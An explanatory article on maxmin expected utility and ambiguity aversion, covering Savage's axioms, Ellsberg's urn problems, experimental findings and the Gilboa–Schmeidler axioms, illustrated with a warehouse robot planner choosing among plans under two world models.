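# Maxmin expected utility and the objections to planning against the worst case

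## Choosing a plan when the probabilities are unknown

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. Standard decision theory asks an agent to assign a probability to each possible state of the world, then choose the option with the best average result. An agent with too little evidence to settle on one probability distribution can use a set of them instead. Under the maxmin rule, the agent calculates each option's average result under every distribution in the set and chooses the option whose lowest average is highest.

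Economists proposed maxmin expected utility in the 1980s as a rule for human choosers. More recently, AI researchers have proposed similar rules for planners, which are programs that choose actions by searching over a model of the world that is bound to be wrong in places. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether anyone should plan against the worst case in this way, and their disagreement depends on a few points of decision theory.

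### States, acts and outcomes

The usual way of describing a decision comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents its two basic ingredients as states and outcomes. States are the ways the world might be, which the agent cannot control and is unsure about. Outcomes are the good or bad things that can happen to the agent. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. For instance, going for a stroll without an umbrella yields a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains. Taking the umbrella yields a fairly comfortable stroll either way.

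Utilities are numbers that measure how good the outcomes are for the agent. Unlike a ranking, they also show how the gaps between outcomes compare. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They would be just as happy with Bangkok as with a lottery that gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so a utility of 40 means nothing by itself.

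### What a planner does

An AI planner faces a decision of the same form. It uses a world model, which predicts what happens next given the present situation and a candidate action. In current systems, the world model is usually a neural network trained on video or a robot's recorded movements. The planner feeds each prediction back into the model with the next action to predict the result of a whole sequence. It does this for many sequences and picks the one with the best predicted result. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) traces the common approach to certainty equivalence, a principle from control theory under which actions are chosen as if the learned model were the true environment. Many planners carry out only the first action of the chosen sequence and then plan again from what they observe, which corrects some of the errors.

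To choose the best sequence of actions, a planner needs a way to score sequences. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives a typical score, which is the expected sum of the rewards the model predicts at each step plus an estimate of the value of everything after the last step. Other planners score a sequence by how close its predicted end comes to a goal, such as a picture of the finished task. There are far too many possible sequences to try them all, so planners sample. One popular method, the cross-entropy method, might draw 300 random sequences, keep the 30 with the best scores, draw 300 more that resemble those 30, and continue for 30 rounds in total, scoring 9,000 candidates for a single plan.

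A long search of this kind can drift towards plans that the model overrates. On a simulated navigation task, Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that the share of problems solved peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, even though the predicted results kept improving. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, explain more generally that once prediction errors are large, the best-scoring candidate is usually the one whose score is most inflated.

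### Three plans and two models

Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry crates across a wet floor, and its designers have two world models that fit the data about equally well. In model M1 the tyres grip on wet concrete, and in M2 they slip. The robot can cross at full speed (Bold), cross slowly (Mixed) or take a long detour over dry floor (Safe). The two models predict the following utilities, on a scale from 0 to 100.

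| Plan | Utility if M1 is right | Utility if M2 is right | Expected utility if M1 has probability p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | 100 | 0 | 100p |
| Mixed | 70 | 30 | 30 + 40p |
| Safe | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In Savage's terms, the two states are "M1 is right" and "M2 is right", and each complete plan is an act. The table has no column for a world that neither model describes. This is a general limit of the approach. Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009) point out in *Decision theory under uncertainty* that the classical theory takes the list of states as given and assumes it covers every relevant future.

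The last column holds the expected utility of each plan, which is the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities of the states. For an act f, a probability function P and a utility function u,

U(f) = P(s₁) × u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂) × u(f(s₂)) + …

with one term for each state. With only two states, one number p fixes the whole distribution, since M2 must have probability 1 − p. Mixed, for example, comes to 70p + 30(1 − p), or 30 + 40p.

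An agent that maximises expected utility picks the plan with the highest number in that column. Bold beats Mixed when 100p is greater than 30 + 40p, which happens when p is above 0.5. Mixed beats Safe when 30 + 40p is greater than 40, which happens when p is above 0.25. So the agent picks Bold if p is above 0.5, Safe if p is below 0.25, and Mixed in between. Close to these thresholds, a small mistake about p lowers expected utility very little, but a large mistake can lower it substantially. An agent that acts on 0.6 when it should have used 0.2 picks Bold, worth 20, instead of Safe, worth 40.

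The value of p should change as evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The new probability of M1 after an observation E is

P(M1 | E) = P(E | M1) × P(M1) / P(E).

Suppose the agent starts with p = 0.4, so that Mixed is best, and the robot first tries its tyres on a small wet patch. The probability that they hold is 0.9 under M1 and 0.3 under M2, so the overall probability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. If they hold, the probability of M1 rises to 0.36/0.54, or two thirds, and Bold becomes the best plan. If they slip, the probability of M1 drops to 0.04/0.46, or about 0.09, and Safe becomes the best plan.

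### The sure-thing principle

Savage justified weighing options in this way by starting from preferences instead of probabilities. He listed conditions that an agent's preferences between acts ought to satisfy, and proved that any agent that satisfies all of them chooses as if it were maximising expected utility with a single probability function. The first condition is that the agent can rank all its acts from best to worst, with no cycles. The condition that matters most for ambiguity is the sure-thing principle.

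Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is considering buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy even without knowing who will win.

In the formal version, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, that shared outcome should not affect the choice between them. Suppose a power cut would leave both Bold and Safe with a utility of 10. The agent can then ignore power cuts when it compares the two plans, and its ranking of them must stay the same if a power cut would instead leave both at 90. Anyone who maximises expected utility obeys this principle automatically. If the power cut has probability q, the expected utilities of Bold and Safe both contain the term 10q, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

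Baccelli and Hartmann point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2023) that Savage treated the principle as a loose idea that motivates several of his axioms. Today nearly all decision theorists use the name, as this section does, for just one of those axioms, the condition on shared outcomes. Most alternatives to expected utility weaken this axiom. An agent that satisfies all of the axioms behaves as though it had one definite value of p, however little it knows about tyres and wet floors, so a theory that avoids this must weaken or drop at least one axiom.

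### Risk and ambiguity

Savage's theorem puts almost no limit on p beyond requiring it to be a probability distribution. Etner and colleagues find this troubling for new hazards with little data. An agent with no information about a hazard must still choose a distribution, and then acts exactly as it would towards a well-documented hazard with the same probabilities.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that we can measure, either by calculation or from past frequencies, and "uncertainty" for the kind we cannot measure, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group of similar cases. Decision theorists now often call the second kind ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, though some authors use "uncertainty" for any choice in which the odds are not given. A bet on a fair roulette wheel involves risk, whereas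 the choice between M1 and M2 involves ambiguity, because there is no long record of warehouses showing how often M1 turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiments with urns of coloured balls are the standard evidence that many people treat the two kinds differently.

It is less clear that they ought to. Knight thought the distinction often makes no practical difference to someone facing an isolated case, because such a person turns an opinion into a rough probability and treats it like any other. Savage's followers recommend something close to this.

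The simplest way to assign a probability when it is unknown is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, which here means setting p to 0.5. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this essentially arbitrary, since by assumption the agent has no more reason to believe in equal probabilities than in any others. In the wet floor example, Bold and Mixed tie at p = 0.5, so the assumption does not settle the choice. If the designers split M2 into two variants, one for worn tyres and one for new ones, and treat the three models as equally likely, p falls to a third and Mixed wins outright, although nobody has learned anything new about the floor. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, conclude that an agent without enough information to form a probability does better to admit it than to pretend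 otherwise.

### When only a range is known

An agent that does not know the probability p can often still rule out some values of it. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, and gives the example of a probability known only to lie between 10% and 20%. A very narrow range is almost the same as risk, while a range from 1% to 99% is close to complete ignorance.

A credal set describes states of knowledge like these. It is the set of all probability distributions that the agent treats as admissible. The name comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one probability function and the committee as a whole represents the agent's beliefs. Theorists usually assume that the set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed, meaning that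 it includes its boundary. For the robot, such a set is an interval of values of p with both ends included.

The agent may need only a range for p. If p lies between 0.55 and 0.9, Bold is best at every value in that range, so the agent can choose it without narrowing p further. Sunstein similarly argues that a regulator needs no probabilities to adopt a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion.

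Suppose that p lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Bold's expected utility then runs from 20 to 60 and Mixed's from 38 to 54, while Safe's stays at 40. Safe is best at the bottom of the range of p, Mixed in the middle and Bold at the top, so the committee is split. Comparing the ranges of expected utility can also mislead, because their ends may belong to different values of p. Bold is worth 20 only when p is 0.2, and Mixed is worth 54 only when p is 0.6, so Mixed never leads Bold by 34 points, and its largest lead is 18, when p is 0.2.

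If the agent has a definite opinion about p but hasn't worked it out, more thought might narrow the range. But if the evidence supports nothing sharper than "between 0.2 and 0.6", maximising expected utility gives no answer, and the agent needs another rule for choosing with a set of probabilities. One candidate is the maxmin rule, which judges each plan by its lowest expected utility across the set. Is it rational to judge plans this way, and does the answer change when the chooser is a powerful search over flawed models?

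## Ellsberg's urns and the meaning of ambiguity aversion

Ellsberg's two urn problems are the best-known reason for doubting Savage's axioms. Many people make choices in them that no single probability distribution can explain, and some stick to those choices even after learning which axiom they violate.

### Two urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg asks the reader to imagine two urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or black. The known urn holds 50 of each colour. The unknown urn may hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100. The player bets on a colour, draws one ball from an urn, and wins $100 if the ball is that colour and nothing otherwise.

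Within either urn, people typically do not care which colour they bet on. But most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the known urn to the unknown one, both when betting on red and when betting on black. A small minority preferred the unknown urn both times, and others were indifferent.

Suppose someone in the majority had a probability for drawing red from the unknown urn. Their choice on red means this probability is below 1/2, and their choice on black means the probability of black is also below 1/2. But the two must add up to 1, so no such probability exists. The minority have the same problem, with both probabilities above 1/2.

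Knight had imagined the same comparison forty years earlier, and thought that a person who did not know the contents of an urn would in practice have to treat the colours as equally likely. Ellsberg's respondents did not feel they had to. When asked to suppose they had drawn one red and one black ball from the unknown urn, or two of each, they were somewhat less reluctant to bet on it but would still pay much less to do so than to bet on the known urn.

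### One urn with three colours

A second problem tests the sure-thing principle directly. The version below comes from *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) and uses 120 balls instead of Ellsberg's 90. The urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. The player draws one ball, and the four bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Winning balls out of 120 |
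| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| f2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 to 80 |
| f3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 to 120 |
| f4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

The player first chooses between f1 and f2, then between f3 and f4. A very common pattern is to prefer f1 to f2 and f4 to f3, which means taking the bet with a known number of winning balls each time. No probability function P fits these two choices:

f1 over f2 implies P(black) > P(red).

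f4 over f3 implies P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow), so P(red) > P(black).

The player's utility function makes no difference to this proof. The only prizes are 0 and 10, so anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers 10 to 0 takes whichever bet is more likely to win.

Both f1 and f2 pay 0 on yellow. Raising that shared payment to 10 turns f1 into f3 and f2 into f4, and changes nothing else. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers f1 to f2 should therefore also prefer f3 to f4, but people commonly prefer f1 to f2 and f4 to f3.

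By the reasoning of Savage's businessman, the reversal is a mistake, because the choice doesn't matter if the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, both pairs of bets offer the same choice between black and red. People who reverse can reply that adding yellow to a bet on red removes all doubt about its odds, since there could be any number of red balls up to 80 but there are exactly 80 red and yellow balls together. Adding yellow to a bet on black introduces doubt about its odds. Etner and colleagues call red and yellow complements because the player has information about the two together that can't be divided into information about each. An agent that obeys the sure-thing principle cannot take this connection between the colors into account.

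Ellsberg also noticed that the simplest worst-case rule does not explain the pattern. All four bets can pay 0, so a player who looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent among them. The maxmin rule does reproduce the pattern, because it compares each bet's lowest expected utility over the possible contents of the urn rather than its lowest prize.

### What counts as ambiguity aversion

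Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds over bets with the same prizes but unknown odds. The preference has to hold both when the player bets on an uncertain event and when the player bets against it. In the two-urn problem, this means preferring the known urn for red and for black. In the three-colour problem, it means preferring f1 to f2 and f4 to f3. Any one of these choices alone could be explained in several other ways.

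Risk aversion is a dislike of variable outcomes even when their probabilities are known. A risk-averse person might value an even chance of winning 10 at only 4. But risk aversion lowers the value of a bet on the known urn and an equally probable bet on the unknown urn by the same amount, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Camerer and Weber (1992), in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, use two coins to illustrate how ambiguity aversion differs. One has been flipped thousands of times and found fair, and the other has been flipped only twice, landing heads once and tails once. Many people think that both coins are probably fair and still prefer to bet on the first. They face the same risk with either coin, but they are more confident about the odds of the first.

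A player may also be pessimistic about one colour. Suppose the player guesses that the urn holds 20 red balls and 60 yellow ones. Then f1 has 40 winning balls against 20 for f2, so the player takes f1. But f3 has 100 winning balls against 80 for f4, so the player also takes f3. This pair of choices is consistent with Savage's axioms. Ellsberg called people who choose f1 and f4 conservative rather than pessimistic. By this he meant that they do not expect the worst but act as though it were somewhat more likely than they believe.

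Suspicion of the experimenter is harder to separate from ambiguity aversion. A player who thinks someone filled the urn in advance with very few red balls has an ordinary belief about its contents, and will take f1 and f3. But a player who thinks the experimenter can change the contents after seeing the bet expects no red balls when holding f2 and no yellow balls when holding f3, so f1 and f4 are the best choices under ordinary expected utility. The table of bets then misdescribes the problem, because it assumes that the colour of the ball does not depend on the bet. Experimenters can reduce this suspicion by letting people pick their own colour.

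These distinctions are enough for urns, but a theory of choice needs a definition that applies to any set of acts. *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion* (Epstein 1999) gives one by comparing agents. The definition starts with a list of events whose odds count as known, and an act is unambiguous if its outcomes depend only on events from the list. Agent B is more ambiguity-averse than agent A if, whenever A likes an unambiguous act at least as much as some other act, B does too. An agent is ambiguity-averse in absolute terms if it is more ambiguity-averse than at least one agent that judges acts only by the probabilities of their outcomes under a single probability function.

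In the three-colour problem, f1 and f4 are the unambiguous bets. Someone who prefers them passes Epstein's test on these four bets, since we can choose an A who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 and so is indifferent within both pairs. Someone who prefers f2 and f3 fails whichever A we choose. If A thinks black is at least as likely as red, A likes f1 at least as much as f2, but the person being tested does not. If A thinks red is at least as likely as black, A likes f4 at least as much as f3, and again the person being tested does not.

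Epstein considers it a limitation that the list of events with known odds has to come from outside the theory. Surprisingly, two events can also be on the list when their overlap is not. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls in four colours, with 50 that are red or blue and 50 that are green or blue. The odds of drawing "red or blue" and of drawing "green or blue" are both known, but the number of blue balls could be anywhere from 0 to 50.

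Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci proposed a definition in 2002 that needs no such list. As Formenti (2026) describes it in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, they compare uncertain acts only with constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. B is more averse than A if, whenever B would take an uncertain act over a sure outcome, A would too. The neutral agents are those that maximise expected utility. A person may prefer a sure outcome because of risk aversion alone, a problem that Epstein raises about comparisons of this form. The comparison therefore isolates ambiguity aversion only between agents with the same attitude to risk.

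### How many people are averse

Ellsberg reported what people said about imaginary bets and did not run a controlled experiment. Camerer and Weber review the studies that followed, starting with one by Becker and Brownson in 1964. About half of their subjects were ambiguity-averse in the two-urn problem. Becker and Brownson then offered the averse half a chance to win $1 and measured how much they would give up to draw from an urn with exactly 50 red balls. When the alternative was an urn with anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls, they gave up an average of 72% of the bet's expected value, or about 36 of 50 cents. When the alternative held between 40 and 60 red balls, they gave up 28%. These amounts are large, but they come only from subjects already identified as averse.

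The share of people who are ambiguity-averse also depends on the problem. In 1968 MacCrimmon gave 35 business executives three problems of Ellsberg's type, some about share prices or national output instead of urns. Only 10% showed Ellsberg's pattern. But almost half of the executives were ambiguity-averse when they chose between investing in countries with a record of past frequencies and in countries without one.

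Halevy (2007) ran a more detailed experiment, reported in *Ellsberg Revisited*, using four urns of ten balls each. Subjects at the University of British Columbia picked a colour for each urn and then named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A randomly generated offer decided whether they sold, which was meant to give them a reason to name their price honestly. One group played for a prize of $2 per urn and another for $20.

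| Urn | Contents | Mean price, $2 prize (104 people) | Mean price, $20 prize (38 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | 5 red, 5 black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown | any mixture | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Eleven tickets | a random ticket, numbered 0 to 10, sets the number of red balls | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| Two tickets | a random ticket makes the balls all red or all black | $0.95 | $7.74 |

On average, people valued the unknown urn 17% below the known one when the prize was $2 and 20% below it when the prize was $20, so higher stakes did not remove the effect. Individuals varied a great deal, and only 28 of the 142 subjects priced both urns exactly the same. This probably understates how many were neutral, because subjects in the $2 round set their prices by moving a lever on a screen, and even a one-cent difference classed them as not neutral.

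The other 114 were not all averse to ambiguity. With the $2 prize, the most averse subject priced the unknown urn $1.26 below the known one, while the most ambiguity-seeking subject priced it $1.20 above. Ellsberg had suggested that people seek ambiguity because they consider how good their prospects might reasonably be, while cautious people consider how bad they might be.

Another way to measure the strength of the preference is to make the known bet gradually worse until the person is indifferent between the bets. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, looked for this point in experiments. Ellsberg found that many people still chose the known urn when it held 49 winning balls and 51 losing ones, so they were not just using the preference to break ties. They would switch if the odds got bad enough.

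### Unknown odds and two-stage lotteries

The odds are known for both of Halevy's ticket urns. The average number of red balls is five in each case, so the chance of winning is exactly 1/2, as it is with the known urn. To calculate this, one multiplies the probability of each ticket by the chance of winning if that ticket is drawn and adds up the results, which is called reducing a compound lottery.

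Only 23 of the 142 subjects priced the known urn and both ticket urns equally, and 22 of those 23 also put the same price on the unknown urn. Of the other 119, 113 were not neutral about ambiguity. Part of this link comes from 17 people who named half the prize for every urn, but it remains strong without them.

This is awkward for anyone who sees ambiguity aversion as a sensible response to missing information. A person who objects only to unknown odds should place a lower value on the unknown urn but not on the ticket urns. The standard version of maxmin expected utility makes the same prediction, since it treats known odds in the ordinary way. Only one subject behaved this way. The results suggest instead that many people think of the unknown urn as a lottery over possible contents, and misjudge it much as they misjudge the ticket urns. Halevy points out that some versions of the maxmin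 theory have no known odds built in and make no prediction about the ticket urns.

Later experiments found a looser connection. In *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, most of the ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound lotteries, and almost a quarter of the subjects who did reduce them were not ambiguity-neutral. This last group all came from the more quantitatively skilled part of the sample, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain their attitudes to ambiguity. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, found that most people reduced compound lotteries correctly when the probabilities were objective and simple enough. Attitudes to ambiguity were much more closely related to how people handled compound lotteries with a subjective layer. Trouble with calculation probably explains some but not all ambiguity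 aversion.

Two other findings fit badly with the idea that people are calmly protecting themselves against bad odds. In *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) found that people were ambiguity averse when they evaluated a clear bet and a vague one together, but that the aversion seemed to disappear when they evaluated only one. The vague bet's worst outcome is the same either way. Jabarian (2022) describes an experiment in which people may avoid ambiguity even when the bet with known odds is objectively worse for them. If the ambiguous bet has better odds whatever the urn contains, a person following the maxmin rule would choose it.

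### Whether people stand by their choices

Ambiguity aversion would not be rational merely because nearly everyone showed it. People also often judge an event to be less likely than one particular way it could happen, though it can't be, and they tend to be embarrassed when someone explains the mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein therefore adopt a test from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational for a person who does not regret it after analyzing the decision, without learning any new facts.

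Some of the economists Ellsberg informally questioned, including Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms. Howard Raiffa tended to break them and felt guilty about it. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, broke the axioms, thought again, and still wanted to keep their choices. Ellsberg declined to call such people irrational and noted that he was one of them. MacCrimmon's executives read arguments for and against Ellsberg's pattern, and their choices did not change.

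Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran a better-known test in 1974 with problems that the economist Maurice Allais had devised. Each subject chose twice between a safer lottery and a riskier one. In each choice, both lotteries give one outcome with the same high probability, and the two choices differ only in what that outcome is. Under the sure-thing principle, a person who takes the safer lottery once should take it both times. Slovic and Tversky gave each subject an argument for the opposite choice and asked them to choose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common behaviour.

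They had only 29 subjects, and no money was at stake. When experimenters later repeated the design with 147 people who played for money, 60 broke the principle before reading an argument and 61 did so afterwards. The total barely changed, but 32 people switched to obeying the principle and 33 to breaking it. Many of these people evidently had no firm view and could see the point of whichever argument they read.

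Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found more support for the sure-thing principle using a different procedure. They first asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% picked the principle. Three quarters of these people then broke it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict, 34% of this group changed their choices and 16% gave up the principle. People apparently find the principle more attractive as a general rule than in a particular case where it conflicts with what they want to choose.

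The odds in Allais's problems are known, so these last experiments bear on the sure-thing principle and not on ambiguity. They are good evidence that people who break the principle often stand by their choice after they notice. They are weaker evidence about whether they are right to do so, because a person may stick to a choice without following the argument against it, or drop it to please the experimenter, and even someone who reflects carefully can be wrong. Formenti considers Ellsberg's pattern defensible on its merits, at least when the stakes are high enough. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think it survives reflection only because people reflect on a single draw from an urn. They argue that anyone who saw where the same preferences lead over a sequence of decisions, as new information arrives, would find them absurd.

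## Maxmin expected utility and its axioms

The choices people commonly make with Ellsberg's urns fit a set of probability distributions but no single one. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that a player who knows too little to settle on one distribution considers a set of them. If the player also dislikes uncertainty, they judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. The working paper became a journal article in 1989, the date economists usually give for the theory.

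For an act f, a utility function u and a credal set C, the value of the act is

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where E_P[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under the distribution P. The agent chooses the act with the highest V.

### The rule at work

In the three-colour urn, 40 of the 120 balls are black, so every distribution in the set has P(black) = 1/3. P(red) can be anything from 0 to 2/3. If the prizes of 10 and 0 have utilities 10 and 0, the four bets come out as follows.

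| Bet | Pays 10 on | Expected utility | Lowest when | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f1 | black | 10 × 1/3 | always the same | 10/3 |
| f2 | red | 10 × P(red) | P(red) = 0 | 0 |
| f3 | black or yellow | 10 × (1 − P(red)) | P(red) = 2/3 | 10/3 |
| f4 | red or yellow | 10 × 2/3 | always the same | 20/3 |

The rule ranks f1 above f2 and f4 above f3, as many people do. It evaluates the two ambiguous bets with different distributions, one with no red balls for f2 and one with no yellow balls for f3, but the agent need not suspect that anyone is changing the urn.

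For the warehouse robot, the choice depends on the range of p, the probability that the tyres grip.

| Range of p | V(Bold) | V(Mixed) | V(Safe) | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 30 | 40 | Safe |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 20 | 38 | 40 | Safe |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 40 | 46 | 40 | Mixed |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 40 | Bold |

So the rule does not always favour the most cautious plan. In this example only the bottom of the range matters, because none of the three plans does better when the tyres slip. The agent therefore acts like an expected utility maximiser who takes p to be its lowest admissible value. If there were a plan that worked best on a slippery floor, the top of the range would matter too.

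When p can be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest expected utility of a plan is its utility under the worse of the two models. The same holds for any finite list of world models, because a plan's expected utility under a mixture of models is an average of its expected utilities under each of them and so can't fall below the lowest one. A planner therefore only has to score each plan once per model, even if the credal set also contains every mixture of the models.

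Gilboa and Schmeidler did not claim that the idea was new. Cedric Smith had proposed using an interval of probabilities in 1961. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald had recommended minimising the largest expected loss when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it, which amounts to maximising the lowest expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler listed conditions on an agent's preferences and proved that an agent satisfies them exactly when it chooses by this rule, as Savage had done for expected utility.

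### Acts that pay out lotteries

The conditions involve mixing acts, so Gilboa and Schmeidler use a setting that makes mixing easy, introduced by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963. The outcome of an act in each state is a lottery with known odds. The state is like the result of a horse race whose odds nobody knows, and the lottery is like a spin of a roulette wheel after the race.

For a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g is the act that yields, in each state s, the lottery f(s) with probability α and the lottery g(s) with probability 1 − α. The utility of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes, so the mixture's utility in each state is the average of the utilities of f and g, weighted by α and 1 − α. For example, an even mixture of Bold and Safe has utility 70 if the tyres grip and 20 if they slip. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state.

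The lotteries are a convenience, since ordinary acts can take their place. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, point out that if the range of outcomes is rich enough, there is always an ordinary act with the same utilities as the mixture. For example, a crossing at moderate speed worth 70 on a grippy floor and 20 on a slippery one could replace an even mixture of Bold and Safe.

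### The six axioms

Below, f ≽ g means the agent considers f at least as good as g, f ≻ g means it strictly prefers f, and f ~ g means it is indifferent. The numbers α and β lie strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak order | f ≽ g or g ≽ f; if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h | The agent can rank all acts, with no cycles. |
| Certainty-independence | For constant h: f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h | Mixing both acts with the same constant act never reverses a preference. |
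| Continuity | If f ≻ g and g ≻ h, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g and g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h for some α and β | If g lies between f and h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse. |
| Monotonicity | If f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s, then f ≽ g | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. |
| Uncertainty aversion | If f ~ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f | A mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. |
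| Non-degeneracy | f ≻ g for some f and g | The agent is not indifferent between all acts. |

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if there is a utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set C such that the agent ranks acts by V. If the sixth axiom also holds, C is unique. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

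Expected utility theory shares most of these axioms but uses the full independence axiom, which requires that mixing both acts with any act h, constant or not, preserve the preference between them. Full independence has the same role as the sure-thing principle in Savage's theory.

### Why it matters what an act is mixed with

The three-colour urn shows why Gilboa and Schmeidler restrict the axiom to constant acts. The maxmin agent values f1, the bet on black, at 10/3 and f2, the bet on red, at 0, so it prefers f1. We then mix each bet evenly with one that pays 10 on yellow.

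- The mixture with f1 is worth 5 on black, 0 on red and 5 on yellow. Its expected utility is lowest when P(red) is 2/3, so V = 5/3.
- The mixture with f2 is worth 0 on black, 5 on red and 5 on yellow. Its expected utility is 5 × 2/3 whatever the urn contains, so V = 10/3.

The preference has reversed. The two mixtures are in effect f3 and f4 at half the stakes, so this is Ellsberg's pattern again, and it occurs for the same reason: the bet on yellow removes the ambiguity from f2 and adds some to f1. Mixing with a sure payment of 10 instead gives values of 20/3 for the f1 mixture and 5 for the f2 mixture. The original preference remains because a sure payment can't hedge against ambiguity.

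Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, defend this kind of reversal with an even simpler case. There are two states, and the agent knows nothing about their probabilities. Act f is worth 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, while g is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The agent might be indifferent between them. But mixing each act evenly with f leaves f as uncertain as before and turns g into a sure 1/2. Gilboa and colleagues see no cause for embarrassment if the agent now prefers the mixture containing g, because it can give a sensible reason for the change. They find it harder to imagine a sensible reason for changing one's mind after mixing both acts with a constant.

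Certainty-independence still implies that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome, or shrinking all the differences between outcomes in the same proportion, does not change an agent's ranking of acts. The agent's caution therefore cannot depend on how much is at stake or on how well off it already is. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2010), in *A more robust definition of multiple priors*, consider this a significant restriction, since economists commonly allow a person's attitude to ordinary risk to change with wealth. Halevy's average discounts for the unknown urn were similar for both prizes, roughly as the axiom implies, but even the larger prize was small.

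Even when the degree of caution is fixed, maxmin differs more from expected utility at larger stakes. With p between 0.2 and 0.6, V(Bold) is 20, which is 20 below Bold's expected utility at the middle of the range. If all the utilities were a tenth as large, the difference would be only 2. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) makes a similar point more generally. Under maxmin, the violations of independence that take the agent far from expected utility involve acts with large stakes.

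### The preference for hedging

The uncertainty aversion axiom makes the rule cautious. In the two-state case, an even mixture of f and g is worth 1/2 in either state, because each act makes up for the other's losses. An agent that satisfies the axiom must like this hedge at least as much as f or g alone. Some critics of ambiguity aversion reply that an agent could get the same protection by tossing a coin to choose between f and g.

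Ghirardato and colleagues show how much depends on this one axiom by keeping the other five and varying it.

- If the agent is always indifferent to hedging, so that αf + (1 − α)g ~ f whenever f ~ g, it maximises expected utility with a single distribution.
- If the agent always likes hedging at least weakly, it follows the maxmin rule.
- If the agent is indifferent to mixing acts that never move in opposite directions from one state to another, and may feel either way about other mixtures, it follows a rule called Choquet expected utility.

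Before the maxmin theory, Schmeidler had developed Choquet expected utility, which gives each event a weight. The weights need not add up the way probabilities do. For the three-colour urn, they could be 0 for red, 0 for yellow and 2/3 for "red or yellow". With these weights, the four bets have the same values as under maxmin. The two rules agree whenever the weights are convex, meaning that for any events A and B, the weights of "A or B" and "A and B" add up to at least as much as the weights of A and B. But some credal sets do not correspond to any such weights. Formenti considers maxmin easier to work with and arguably more intuitive.

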